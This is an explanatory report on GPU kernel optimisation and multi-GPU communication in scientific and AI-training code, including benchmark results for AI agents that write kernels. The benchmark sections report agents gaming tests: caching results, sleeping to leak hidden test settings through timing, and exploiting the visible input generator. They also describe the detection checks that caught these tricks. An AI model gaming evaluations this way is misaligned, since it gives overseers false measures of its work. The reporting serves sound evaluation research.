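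A kernel can also fall short of both limits because its threads are waiting for individual values to arrive. Han, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts*, profiled 50 untuned kernels. They classed a kernel as compute-bound if it used more than 30% of the arithmetic throughput, bandwidth-bound if only its memory use passed 30%, and latency-bound if neither did. They found 24 latency-bound kernels, 15 bandwidth-bound and 11 compute-bound. After an AI system tuned the kernels, only 8 of the 24 were still latency-bound, and most of the other 16 had become bandwidth-bound.

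The engineer has to profile again after every change because each improvement can expose a different limit. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) describes an AI agent that works this way. It uses the roofline model to classify the kernel, then runs only the profiling tools that suit that class.

### Three kernels on an A100

A stencil is a kernel that computes each cell's new value from the cell and its neighbours, as the heat formula did along a line. In three dimensions a cell has six nearest neighbours, which makes seven points:

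new value = a × centre + b × (sum of the six neighbours)

The sum takes five additions, and the rest takes two multiplications and one addition, for eight operations per cell. If the neighbours' values are still in fast memory from earlier cells, the kernel reads one new eight-byte number and writes one, 16 bytes in total. The intensity is 8/16 = 0.5 operations per byte. At that intensity, memory bandwidth limits the A100 to 1.0 trillion operations per second, about a tenth of its double-precision peak, so extra arithmetic units would not make this stencil faster.

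The product of two 4096 × 4096 matrices, by contrast, is limited by arithmetic. With *n* = 4096, each of the *n*² results is a sum of *n* products, which makes 2*n*³ operations in total, about 137 billion. In 16-bit numbers, the two inputs and the result take up 6*n*² bytes, about 101 million, so the intensity is *n*/3, or about 1,365 operations per byte. The A100's tensor cores, which multiply small matrices in a single instruction, have a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second. This moves the corner of the roof to 153 operations per byte, still far below the product's intensity. The arithmetic takes at least 0.44 milliseconds, while moving the matrices once takes 0.05 milliseconds. Without tensor cores, the A100's 16-bit peak is 78 trillion operations per second, and the product takes four times as long.

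The third kernel comes from training. Adam is a widely used refinement of the update rule *w* − η*g*. For each weight it keeps a running average *m* of the gradient and another, *v*, of the gradient's square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η × (m/c₁) / (√(v/c₂) + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old values fade from the averages, *c*₁ and *c*₂ correct for the averages starting at zero, and ε prevents division by zero. The three lines contain three, four and seven operations, for a total of 14. The kernel reads *w*, *g*, *m* and *v* and writes *w*, *m* and *v*, so it moves seven numbers, or 28 bytes in single precision. The intensity is 14/28 = 0.5 operations per byte, the same as for the stencil.

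| Kernel | Operations | Bytes moved | Operations per byte | A100 peak (trillion/s) | Attainable (trillion/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-point stencil, double precision | 8 per cell | 16 per cell | 0.5 | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| 4096 × 4096 matrix product, 16-bit | 137 billion | 101 million | 1,365 | 312 | 312 |
| Adam update, single precision | 14 per weight | 28 per weight | 0.5 | 19.5 | 1.0 |

Someone who can get the stencil to run at close to full memory bandwidth can do the same for Adam. Adam is easier because updating a weight doesn't require its neighbours' values. Several other neural-network kernels also do little arithmetic for the data they read and write. Han and colleagues found that normalisations, loss functions and activation functions (the simple formulas a network applies to each number between matrix products) were mostly latency-bound.

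They list stencils among the mainly compute-bound tasks, which seems to conflict with the roofline. But only two of the five kernels in their stencil group are of the kind described here. The other three are two convolutions and a pooling operation, and a convolution with a 32 × 32 filter does about 2,000 operations for each result. Their rule also labels a kernel compute-bound once its arithmetic use passes 30%, however busy the memory is.

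### Choosing the remedy

Memory-bound kernels run faster when they move fewer bytes or use more of the bytes they move. The simplest remedy is to rearrange memory accesses so that threads read adjacent locations, which helped FESOM2's kernels. An A100 fetches data in 32-byte pieces, so threads that read eight-byte numbers from scattered locations may use only a quarter of each piece.

In tiling, a group of threads copies a block of data into the small, fast memory on the chip and uses it several times. Without this reuse, a stencil would read seven numbers and write one for every cell, and its intensity would fall from 0.5 to 0.125. Tiling matters even more for the matrix product. Without reuse, each multiplication and addition needs two fresh 16-bit numbers, so the intensity is only 0.5. With tiles *b* numbers wide, each number is used in *b* multiplications and the intensity rises to *b*/2.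 A tile 128 wide gives an intensity of 64. The remaining reuse has to come from the GPU's larger cache, which lets different tiles share what they read.

Fusion combines kernels that would otherwise write intermediate results to memory and read them back. If a programmer writes Adam as 14 separate array operations, the GPU moves 128 bytes per weight, compared with 28 for a single fused kernel. For a network with a billion weights, fusion reduces the minimum time per update from 63 milliseconds to 14. Merging successive loops over the same fields speeds up climate codes in the same way.

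Shorter number formats reduce the number of bytes. The stencil would run up to twice as fast in single precision, if the extra rounding error is acceptable for the simulation. Training frameworks use 16-bit numbers for much of their work, so their developers rely on shorter formats more than climate scientists do.

Once a kernel is compute-bound, these remedies matter less and the aim is to keep the tensor cores busy. The programmer has to lay out the tiles in the pattern the tensor cores require and start copying the next tiles while the current ones are being multiplied. People seldom do this for stencils. A stencil can be rewritten as a matrix product, but that speeds up the arithmetic, which is not what limits it.

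A science system trained only on grid codes might therefore learn little about tensor cores, but many scientific codes also multiply matrices. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) collects 179 scientific kernels. Of these, 52 work on regular grids and 41 belong to dense linear algebra, which includes matrix products. Some of the matrix work comes from programs that model the electrons in a material, and some from the earthquake code SeisSol. The A100's tensor cores accept double-precision numbers, so these codes can use them without losing accuracy.

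Not knowing how to program tensor cores would also do little to stop a developer from building a training framework, because one line of code can call the tuned matrix multiplication routines in NVIDIA's cuBLAS library. The developer needs this skill when no library has the right kernel, for example for a new way of combining a matrix product with the steps around it.

### AI-written kernels since KernelBench

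Most tests of AI systems on this work have used neural-network kernels. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern with 250 tasks written in PyTorch. For each task, a model has to write a kernel that gives the same results faster. The main score, fast_p, is the percentage of tasks on which the kernel is correct and more than *p* times as fast as the PyTorch code. In early 2025 the best models matched PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks.

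Later work has questioned the tasks as well as the scores. *FastKernels* (2026) points out that KernelBench uses old networks such as AlexNet, and that a successor, robust-kbench, had to close loopholes that let a model score without doing the work. *FastKernels* compares AI-written kernels with those in the software that companies use to run language models, a harder standard than PyTorch. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) repeated all 250 tasks with seven newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and kept the fastest correct answer from five attempts. The tasks include 100 single operations, 100 chains of operations that need fusion to run at a competitive speed, and 50 whole networks. Even in this version, Budanaz and colleagues report that an answer that ignores its input still passes on 14 of the problems.

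Han and colleagues built MSKernelBench to cover more than neural networks. Its 50 tasks include seven-point stencils, sparse matrices (which are mostly zeros), Fourier transforms and the attention step of language models. Each task comes in single precision and in a 16-bit format. Their system divides the work among AI agents that plan, write, compile and debug, with up to three rounds of improvement, on an NVIDIA RTX 4090.

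| Share of the 100 MSKernelBench tasks | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 95% |
| Faster than the baseline | 94% | 80% |
| More than twice as fast | 60% | 49% |
| More than four times as fast | 47% | 40% |

These are older models, and the baselines were easy to beat. The baseline for running totals, for instance, adds up the whole list again for every entry. Han and colleagues also compared the results with expert code on six tasks, where the best kernels ran up to 1.8 times as fast as NVIDIA's libraries. The kernels were tested on random inputs of several sizes and could not call those libraries. The agents could read the test program but not change it. Han and colleagues don't report overall scores separately for scientific and neural-network tasks, so we can't tell from MSKernelBench whether the models were better at one than the other.

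They suggest that results on neural-network and scientific kernels might differ because much public writing explains how to speed up the standard operations of language models, so an AI system may succeed on those by recalling a known answer. It has to work out more for itself on scientific kernels. A restricted science system would not have been trained on those explanations, so a general model's score on neural-network kernels probably overstates what the restricted system could do.

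In March, *CUDABench* (2026) still found that models wrote code that compiled but often computed the wrong thing, and that their kernels left much of the hardware unused. By September, the strongest agents largely wrote correct code, at least on physics tasks with complete instructions. In *GPUPhysBench*, Sun, He and colleagues (2026) gave six AI systems 50 tasks on fluids, deformable solids and granular materials. The instructions stated the equations and the numerical method. Each system had one attempt at each task, with 30 minutes for a single operation or an hour for a full simulator.

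| System | Passed | Over half of expert speed | Over 90% of expert speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 66% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 42% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88% | 28% | 16% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86% | 34% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 86% | 38% | 16% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 52% | 34% | 14% |

No kernel was more than 5% faster than the expert version. Sun and colleagues kept the agents from accessing the expert code and the checking program, and graded their work on hidden inputs. They also had Claude Opus 5 audit each run for rule-breaking, such as moving calculations outside the timed part. GLM-5.3 gave correct results on one task but failed it because of the audit.

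The agents came closest to the experts on regular, memory-bound calculations on grids. For every system except Claude Opus 5, all results above 90% of expert speed came from that group. The three fastest systems reached only about a quarter of expert speed on solvers that cover the whole region. Knowing the hardware is not enough for these solvers, because the choice of algorithm decides how many rounds they need. The agents did even worse on collision detection.

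The seven-point stencil and the Adam update are both regular, memory-bound kernels. An agent that tunes the stencil well could probably tune the Adam update too, but *GPUPhysBench* has no neural-network tasks to test this.

### Scientific and neural-network kernels under one judge

*HPCAgent-Bench* allows a closer comparison because one program grades scientific and neural-network kernels by the same rules. Its 722 kernels fall into three tracks: 262 short loops that test particular optimisations, the 179 scientific kernels, and 281 machine-learning kernels. Budanaz and colleagues tested three open-weight models (anyone can download the weights): Qwen3.8-27B, Kimi-K2.7 and OSS-120B. They ran most of the tests on AMD's MI300A, with the models working through Claude Code.

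Some agents in these tests looked for ways around the task. One answer stored its earlier result and appeared to be 5,309 times faster than the baseline on fixed inputs, but it was only 20 times faster on fresh ones. Another agent submitted code that slept for a time computed from the hidden settings, so that the reported speed would reveal them. This didn't help, because the final grade uses inputs from a second secret source. Another 12 answers searched first in the part of the array where the visible input generator always put the match, and they gave wrong results once the graders added an earlier match.

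The roofline also helps detect cheating. A kernel cannot finish before the memory has delivered its data, so the judge flags any run time below half the minimum that the MI300A's memory bandwidth of 5.3 trillion bytes per second allows. This and other checks flagged 54 of 10,633 graded answers for human inspection.

| GPU tasks in *HPCAgent-Bench* | Loops | Scientific | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
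| Qwen3.8-27B solved | 39 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 15 of 20 |
| OSS-120B solved | 39 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 11 of 20 |
| Baseline for speed | parallel CPU code | fastest of three CPU versions | PyTorch on one GPU |

Qwen3.8-27B solved about the same share of scientific and machine-learning tasks, while OSS-120B solved a smaller share of the machine-learning ones. But the machine-learning tasks were harder because they had to work on up to 16 GPUs, so the agent also had to write the communication between GPUs, whereas the scientific ones ran on a single GPU. Their 20 tasks include a matrix product and a step of the AdamW optimizer.

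Speed-ups are even harder to compare across the tracks, because a CPU loop can become far faster on a GPU, while PyTorch leaves little room for improvement. On the GELU activation function, Qwen3.8-27B's typical answer was 1.33 times as fast as PyTorch, and OSS-120B's was slower than PyTorch. On the loops, both models' GPU kernels averaged more than 15 times the speed of the CPU baseline.

Comparing two models on the same tasks avoids the problem of baselines. On the loops, Qwen3.8-27B's GPU kernels gained about 3.3 times as much speed as OSS-120B's. On the nine machine-learning tasks that both models solved, Qwen3.8-27B's answers were 7.3 times as fast as OSS-120B's on one GPU, while Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi-K2.7 were level. OSS-120B was therefore weaker in machine learning than we would expect from its results on loops, which is evidence against treating kernel tuning as one skill that a model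 has or lacks. But nine tasks is a small sample, and results vary a lot between runs. On one text-search kernel, 20 identical runs of Qwen3.8-27B produced speeds ranging from half to 100 times the baseline's.

Budanaz and colleagues also measured how far the models agreed on which kernels were hard. They ranked the kernels by each model's speed-up and correlated the rankings, where 1 means the same order. The correlations were 0.77 to 0.96 on the loop track, 0.58 to 0.71 on the science track and 0.10 to 0.71 on the machine-learning track. They conclude that a result on one track may not hold on another. The low correlations for machine learning may be partly because those kernels ran at close to PyTorch's speed, so small differences could change their order.

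In 20 comparisons, giving the models reference pages on the programming language and on optimisation methods made no difference to speed, cost or the number of tasks solved. Without the tool that reported how fast their code ran, their scientific kernels ran at 0.81 times the speed and their loops at 0.86 times. Han and colleagues likewise found that withholding profiles cut the share of tasks on which DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the baseline from 80% to 69%. Much of the benefit in both fields comes from measuring and trying again. A science system that tunes simulations needs to be able to do this, and a developer could use it on a training kernel without teaching it anything new about the procedure.

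None of these benchmarks trained a model on one kind of kernel and tested it on the other. The models had probably all seen both kinds of code, so a good score on Adam might come from learning about Adam directly. Some developers have trained models specifically to write GPU code, and Han and colleagues name Kevin and CUDA-L1 as examples. Testing such models on stencils would show whether general kernel training helps with science, but for a restricted system the relevant question is whether training on scientific kernels helps with neural-network code. *HPCAgent-Bench* could be used to test this. A model that had never seen neural-network code could train on the benchmark's 441 loop and scientific kernels and then be tested on its machine-learning track.

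## Writing communication between GPUs

The oceanographer's 500 processes must exchange data at every time step. Her model uses halo exchanges between neighbouring ranks and all-reduces across all ranks. Training frameworks rely heavily on all-reduces, among other patterns.

### Exchanging edge values

Suppose that each rank holds a block of 100 × 100 × 100 cells. Before each time step, it needs one layer of cells from each of the six blocks that share a face with its own. A typical exchange goes like this:

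1. The rank copies the outermost cells of each face into a buffer, because the cells of one face usually lie scattered in memory.
2. It tells MPI where to put the values that will arrive from each neighbour (`MPI_Irecv`).
3. It starts sending its six buffers (`MPI_Isend`). These calls return immediately, so the rank can do other work while the messages travel.
4. It updates the cells in the interior of the block, which don't need values from other ranks.
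5. It waits for the messages (`MPI_Waitall`), copies the new values into an extra layer around the block, and updates the remaining cells.

Each face has 10,000 cells, so for one double-precision field the rank sends 60,000 numbers, or 480 kB, out of the 8 MB it holds. Over a 50 GB/s link this takes about 10 microseconds, plus the delay of starting the messages. The time doesn't grow with the number of ranks as long as the blocks stay the same size. But if the same ocean is split among more ranks, the blocks shrink and have more surface for their volume. A block 50 cells wide sends 12% of its cells, compared with 6% for one 100 wide.

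The order of the calls matters because if every rank starts with a send that waits for the receiver, all of them could wait for each other forever. On an irregular mesh like FESOM2's, the program also needs a list of the cells each pair of ranks shares. Building that list is specific to simulation, but the calls that send the data are not.

### Adding up arrays around a ring

The simplest way to do an all-reduce is for rank 0 to collect the arrays from all ranks, add them element by element and send back the result. With 64 ranks and a 14 GB gradient, rank 0 would receive 63 × 14 = 882 GB and then send the same amount. At 50 GB/s, this would take about 35 seconds per training step, and the links between the other ranks would be unused.

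A ring all-reduce spreads the traffic evenly. Each of the *N* ranks cuts its array into *N* equal pieces. It sends only to the next rank and receives only from the previous one, and the last rank sends to the first. With three ranks and pieces A, B and C, the sums build up as follows, where A₀ is rank 0's version of piece A:

| | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | C₂ + C₀ | A₀ + A₁ | B₁ + B₂ |
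| After step 2 | total of B | total of C | total of A |
| After step 3 | totals of B and A | totals of C and B | totals of A and C |
| After step 4 | all three totals | all three totals | all three totals |

In the first half, each rank adds what it receives to its own version of that piece and passes on the sum. This half has the name reduce-scatter, and it takes *N* − 1 steps because each sum has to pick up a contribution from every rank. In the second half, the all-gather, the ranks pass the finished totals around, which takes another *N* − 1 steps. If the whole array has *S* bytes, each rank sends *S*/*N* bytes per step, so

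number of steps = 2(N − 1)

bytes sent by each rank = 2(N − 1)/N × S

The factor 2(*N* − 1)/*N* is 1.5 for four ranks and 1.97 for 64, and it never reaches 2. Adding more ranks therefore hardly changes the amount of data each one has to send. It does add steps, and every message has a fixed delay, the latency α, on top of the time its bytes take at bandwidth *B*. The total time is

T = 2(N − 1) × (α + S/(N × B))

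### A gradient and a pressure sum

With 64 ranks, a bandwidth of 50 GB/s and a latency of 10 microseconds, the ring takes 126 steps. For a 14 GB gradient, the latency adds up to 1.3 milliseconds, while moving the data takes 1.97 × 14/50 = 0.55 seconds. Halving the latency would make no noticeable difference, but doubling the bandwidth would nearly halve the time.

The ranks can't cut the pressure solver's single eight-byte number into 64 pieces, so a running total goes once around the ring, then the final total goes around again. This also takes 126 steps, or 1.3 milliseconds, almost all of it delay. A tree takes only 12 rounds, or 0.12 milliseconds. In the first round the ranks pair up, and one rank in each pair sends its number to the other, which adds the two. This leaves 32 partial sums. The next round leaves 16, and after six rounds one rank has the total. Six more rounds send it back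 to everyone. A solver that needs 200 such sums per time step would spend a quarter of a second on them with a ring and about a fortieth of a second with a tree.

The same tree would be a bad choice for the gradient, because it sends all 14 GB in every round.

| 64 ranks, 50 GB/s, 10 µs per message | Ring | Simple tree |
|---|---|---|
| 14 GB gradient | 0.55 s | 3.4 s |
| 8-byte sum in a pressure solver | 1.3 ms | 0.12 ms |

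Under these assumptions, the two methods take the same time for an array of about 5.7 MB. Communication libraries also have better tree methods that send a large array in pieces, so the gap for large arrays is smaller in practice.

The programmer rarely has to write either algorithm, because MPI and NCCL choose one according to the size of the message. What the programmer writes is nearly the same line in each case:

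```
MPI_Allreduce(MPI_IN_PLACE, &sum, 1, MPI_DOUBLE, MPI_SUM, comm);
MPI_Allreduce(MPI_IN_PLACE, grad, n, MPI_FLOAT, MPI_SUM, comm);
ncclAllReduce(grad, grad, n, ncclFloat, ncclSum, comm, stream);
```

The first line sums one number in a solver, the second sums a gradient with *n* entries, and the third sums the same gradient with NCCL. A system that can write the first line needs only the NCCL manual to write the third.

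A training program also contains small sums like the solver's. In *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026) recorded one training step of Llama 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 16 GPUs. Each GPU took part in 202 collectives of 15 types. Twelve types used rings for arrays of various sizes, and the other three used trees to sum single numbers. These small sums took a negligible share of the time, whereas in a pressure solver they can limit the speed of the whole run.

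### From MPI to training frameworks

About thirty years ago, the MPI standard defined what an all-reduce and the other collectives do. *Purlin* (Aimuyo, Gandhi and Kozyrakis, 2026) still uses those definitions as the basis of a new library for running language models on several GPUs.

People in HPC also knew the ring algorithm before AI developers adopted it. In 2017 the Chinese internet company Baidu published baidu-allreduce, a small library that applied the algorithm to gradients. insideHPC's *Baidu Releases Fast Allreduce Library for Deep Learning* (2017) describes the ring as well known in HPC but underused in deep learning, and The Next Platform likewise called it a traditional HPC idea. insideHPC reports that the ring made training 31 times faster on 40 GPUs, which is 78% of the ideal speedup. The library needed an MPI installation to run, and Baidu offered the code as a template for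 developers of deep-learning frameworks. Tom's Hardware quoted Baidu researcher Andrew Gibiansky, who called the ring "bandwidth-optimal", meaning that no other method transfers less data per rank.

*Horovod* (2018) introduced a library from Uber that made ring reduction easy to use in TensorFlow, Google's software for neural networks. Using several GPUs in TensorFlow had required so many changes to a program that many researchers used only one. Horovod required changing only a few lines, and it could use either MPI or NCCL for the sums. NCCL has since become the usual choice for training on NVIDIA GPUs.

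The algorithm thus moved from scientific computing into AI, which is the direction that matters for a restricted science system, and it needed no new mathematics. But it had been public for years before deep-learning developers used it much. Someone first had to notice that HPC had already solved the problem of averaging gradients.

*Accelerating HPC codes on Intel® Omni-Path Architecture networks* (Boyle, Chuvelev and colleagues, 2017) tested more directly whether the same techniques serve both fields. The two programs tested were Baidu's library and one that did the halo exchange of a particle-physics code for quarks. The quark code uses a four-dimensional grid of space and time, so each of its 16 ranks had eight neighbours. Both programs ran on clusters of Intel processors without GPUs.

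Small memory pages and single-threaded sending slowed both programs. A network card can read data straight from a program's memory, but it first needs the physical address of every memory page, and Linux normally allocates memory in 4 kB pages. For a large message, looking up thousands of pages could take longer than sending the data, so Boyle and colleagues requested 2 MB pages instead. They also found that one thread could not supply data as fast as the network could carry it, so they had eight threads send parts of the data at once, each through its own copy of the MPI communicator (the object that identifies a group of ranks).

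In the halo exchange, using eight threads instead of one raised the speed for messages of about 10 MB from 11 to 41 GB/s, out of a possible 50. With ordinary memory pages, the speed for the largest messages often fell to around 2 GB/s. The whole physics calculation became more than twice as fast. In Baidu's code, the same two changes raised the transfer speed from just over 5 to 35 GB/s. Boyle and colleagues then spread the copying and adding over all the processor's cores instead of one, and the complete all-reduce became ten times faster for large arrays.

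That tenfold gain applies only to the all-reduce. The tests did not include training a network, though the paper's abstract suggests that training itself could become ten times faster. If summing gradients took half of each training step, making it ten times faster would make the whole step about 1.8 times faster. The gain also disappeared for short arrays, where starting 64 threads took more time than it saved. Baidu's code was a demonstration that left a lot of room for improvement. The study is still good evidence of a shared skill, because two of the three changes were the same in the quark code and the gradient code.

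Tools for analysing communication needed more adaptation. Bonato's group started from a program that predicts how much an MPI code slows down when network latency rises. When they applied it unchanged to an all-reduce on 64 GPUs, it underestimated the running time by about 15% and counted 15 network delays in a row instead of 4. It modelled each node as a single process with its own network card and one kind of link. The group had to extend it to cover network cards that carry several streams of data at once, and links that are faster inside a node than between nodes. Scientists whose code runs on nodes with four GPUs have to deal with the same difference in link speed.

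### Four ways to divide a neural network

An ocean model usually divides its work only by region, whereas training frameworks combine several ways of dividing it. One simple way is data parallelism, in which every rank holds all the weights and processes its own examples. When the weights don't fit on one GPU, a common variant stores only a share of them on each rank. The ranks use an all-gather to collect the missing weights just before they need them. Afterwards, they use a reduce-scatter to sum the gradients and give each rank the result for its own share of the weights. These two operations are the two halves of the ring all-reduce, used separately.

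Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a layer. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input *X* by a matrix *A*, applies a simple function *f* to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix *B*. If *P* ranks divide *A* by columns and *B* by rows, then

f(XA)B = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂ + … + f(XA_P)B_P

Each rank can compute one of these terms on its own, and an all-reduce adds them up. This works because *f* acts on each number separately. The next layer can't start until the sum is ready, so frameworks usually keep tensor parallelism on GPUs with very fast links between them.

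In pipeline parallelism, each rank holds a few consecutive layers. The framework splits each batch of examples into smaller parts, so later ranks can work on one part while earlier ranks process another.

In some networks, each layer contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks one or a few of them for each piece of text. Expert parallelism puts the experts on different GPUs, so each rank has to send its pieces of text to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts and get the results back, through an all-to-all exchange. The amount of data sent to each GPU depends on the text, so it is unknown until the router has run.

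*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes these patterns as they occur in training at Meta. The last column of the table is an inference from how scientific programs work.

| Type of parallelism | Main communication | Closest counterpart in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Data | all-reduce of gradients | sums inside a solver, with far less data |
| Data, with the weights shared out | all-gather and reduce-scatter | none that is close |
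| Tensor | sums within each layer | large matrix products spread over many ranks, as in electronic-structure codes |
| Pipeline | messages to the next rank | halo exchange; more closely, radiation codes in which each block waits for the block before it |
| Expert | all-to-all, in varying amounts | particle codes that send each particle to the rank responsible for its new position |

A simulation has little reason to distribute its data and then collect it again, because a rank works on its own cells and seldom needs a whole field. The other patterns all occur somewhere in science, though not in the same program. Someone who had worked only on an ocean model would know halo exchanges and solver sums but might never have written an all-to-all exchange. A restricted science system would probably learn from many kinds of code and so encounter all of these patterns.

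A scientific-computing team would have less experience of combining different types of parallelism. In a large training run, each GPU belongs to several groups at once, one for each type, and the developers have to decide which group gets the fastest links. MPI programs can also divide their ranks into groups, so the mechanism is familiar, but that decision requires knowing how much data each part of the neural network produces.

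### What very large training runs add

Si and colleagues describe NCCLX, an extension of NCCL that Meta developed for its Llama 4 models and for clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs. Such a cluster fills several buildings. The delay between GPUs is 7 times longer between racks than within one rack, 15 times longer between zones of one building and 30 times longer between buildings.

NCCL normally copies a message through its own buffers in small pieces, which is inefficient when delays are long. The copying also uses parts of the GPU that could be multiplying matrices. NCCLX sends data directly from the program's own memory, a method called "zero-copy" that Boyle and colleagues were also trying to speed up on their clusters. For the medium-sized messages of pipeline parallelism, zero-copy was 1.1 to 2.7 times faster than NCCL's copying.

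For tensor parallelism, NCCLX starts multiplying as soon as the first part of the data arrives. In a test on one node, overlapping the multiplication with the transfer made this part of the calculation 1.57 times faster. One rank writes directly into another's memory without waiting for the receiver to act. The MPI standard has included this kind of one-sided transfer since version 2, and NCCLX follows MPI's rules for it. Si and colleagues also drew on work from the MPI community to reduce the overhead of small messages, including a 2014 paper that also had Min Si as first author.

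Other problems come from the number of GPUs. With 96,000 of them, NCCL needed more than four minutes to set up communication, partly because some of the work grows with the square of the number of ranks. NCCLX cut setup time by a factor of up to 11. NCCL also used about 10 GB of each GPU's 80 GB for its buffers, and NCCLX roughly halved that. Across different cluster sizes, NCCLX shortened the training step by up to 12%.

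With so many GPUs, failures are frequent. Meta divided its ranks into groups of about 4,000, each with a full copy of the weights, and wrote an all-reduce that can leave a group out. If one GPU fails, its group stops and the other groups continue with fewer examples per step until a replacement group joins. Training can do without some of its examples for a while, but most simulations can't continue with a part missing, such as a section of the Atlantic in an ocean model. Writing this part of a training framework requires knowing what training can tolerate, which a system would not learn from simulation codes.

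The choice between rings and trees also gets more complicated. For some collectives that span the cluster, Si and colleagues replaced rings with methods whose step count grows only with the logarithm of the number of ranks. But they kept a ring for the all-reduce between groups, because each GPU communicates with only two others and is less likely to overload the links between buildings. The simple formula for the ring leaves out congestion, which matters in a shared network of this size.

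Latency matters little when 64 GPUs exchange gradients, but it becomes important in some large runs. Bonato and colleagues used recorded schedules to predict how higher latency would affect the training of Grok-1, a model with 314 billion parameters. Raising the delay between nodes from 4 microseconds to 1 millisecond, as can occur between distant data centres, changed the predicted time by less than 0.3% on 16 GPUs but increased it from about 11 to 31 seconds on 4,096 GPUs. Latencies of up to about 50 microseconds, the range of good data-centre networks, made little difference, and training Llama 70B on 128 GPUs depended much more on bandwidth. Experience in cutting delays in a pressure solver is therefore useful mainly for the largest or most spread-out training runs.

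Bland, Antunes and colleagues (2026), in *HCCL*, describe a communication library for the MTIA 300, Meta's in-house chip, which mostly trains models that recommend content. The chip has 16 small engines that carry out collectives on their own. Before each collective, such as a ring all-reduce, the main computer gives the engines a list of sends, receives and additions, noting which must wait for which. Within a rack of 16 chips, the library reached 940 GB/s out of a possible 1,000, and large matrix products running at the same time slowed by only about 0.5%. For small messages, NVIDIA's H100 with NCCL was usually faster.

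Bland's group trace their library's origins to MPI, and a scientist would recognise the library's algorithms. But few people outside Meta would have come across the engines, their instructions or their limits, so anyone who joins the project has to learn these from internal documentation, whether they come from science or from AI.

### How well AI systems write communication code

Most programmers call a collective from a library, but companies that train large models also write their own. *CommBench* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can write such code. Experts wrote its 101 tasks or took them from software in real use. Of these, 32 are collectives, 25 are supporting work such as setting up connections, 19 combine communication with calculation in one kernel, 16 send data between two GPUs and 9 are exchanges for expert parallelism. The model gets a description and a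 source file with gaps, and may only fill in the gaps. A program hidden from the model compiles the code, runs it on NVIDIA or AMD hardware and compares it with an expert version.

| *CommBench* | Correct | Correct and at least 95% of expert speed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one attempt | 57.4% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one attempt | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one attempt | 33.7% | 20.8% |
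| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one attempt | 19.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, several attempts | 66.3% | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several attempts | 61.4% | 37.6% |

The last two rows reverse the ranking. A single answer from GPT-5.5 cost $1.91 on average, compared with $0.26 for Gemini and $0.21 for Claude. When Ma's group gave Gemini and Claude repeated attempts, at about the same total cost as one GPT-5.5 answer, both did better than GPT-5.5. After each attempt, the two models received the errors or the measured speed, so they could fix their code and then make it faster. GPT-5.5 got only one attempt, so the comparison shows which model performs better for the money but doesn't establish which is more capable.

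Many failures occurred because the models didn't know a particular library. MSCCL++ and ThunderKittens are specialised libraries for moving data between GPUs, and little public code uses them. One easy ThunderKittens task needed only two kernels of under ten lines each, but only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 solved it. The other models mostly got names or argument types wrong. In a hard MSCCL++ task, no model's code compiled, and most models made up functions or header files. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved all four tasks that used ordinary NCCL and none that used MSCCL++. With five attempts, its overall score rose from 19.8% to 41.6%, but its MSCCL++ score stayed at zero because error messages don't contain enough information for a model to learn an unfamiliar interface.

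All seven models failed a task that asks for a barrier, written with instructions that NVIDIA introduced with its Hopper GPUs, to make some threads wait until others have delivered their data. Ma and colleagues also blame missing knowledge here, and four of the answers did fail because of wrong instructions or arguments. But in the code from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the waiting threads ran before the threads that supply the data, and GPT-5.5's version hung. This ordering mistake is much like the one that makes a halo exchange hang, and writing scientific code gives plenty of practice at avoiding it.

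These scores probably understate what current systems can do. The models tested are older than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which passed every task in *GPUPhysBench*. Even the small open model Qwen3.8-27B solved most of the multi-GPU tasks in *HPCAgent-Bench*. *ParallelKernelBench* (Chan, Paek and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower problem than *CommBench*. Models get PyTorch programs that use NCCL and must rewrite them as faster kernels for the GPUs inside one node.

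*CUCo* (Varadharajan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent for one of the hardest kinds of communication code. Normally the CPU starts each transfer after one kernel ends and before the next begins. On recent GPUs, the threads of a kernel can start transfers themselves and keep calculating while the data travel. Halo-exchange code also overlaps calculation with communication when it updates the interior cells during the exchange, but when a kernel starts its own transfers, the programmer has to interleave the two in much smaller portions.

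CUCo first rewrites the program cautiously, with barriers that make all GPUs wait for each other, until the results are correct. It then searches for faster versions. Before writing each version, a language model must make eight design choices, such as which threads send the data and how much they send at a time. CUCo compiles each version, checks its results and times it, then builds new versions from the best ones. On four neural-network workloads, the final code ran up to 1.57 times faster than the version in which the CPU starts the transfers, and the language model cost less than $10 per workload. For one layer of the language model DeepSeek-V3, it was 12% faster than the usual way of calling DeepEP, a library that experts wrote for this purpose. CUCo's code was faster because it processed the data already on each GPU while the rest was in transit. Without the first stage, CUCo spent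 more than a quarter of its search on versions that hung or failed to compile.

Language models have learned almost nothing about NCCL's interface for starting transfers from inside a kernel. Varadharajan and colleagues got around this by putting the documentation and a working example in the prompt. Budanaz and colleagues had found that reference pages made no difference when models tuned kernels, but those pages probably covered material the models had already learned. Documentation may matter much more for an unfamiliar interface.

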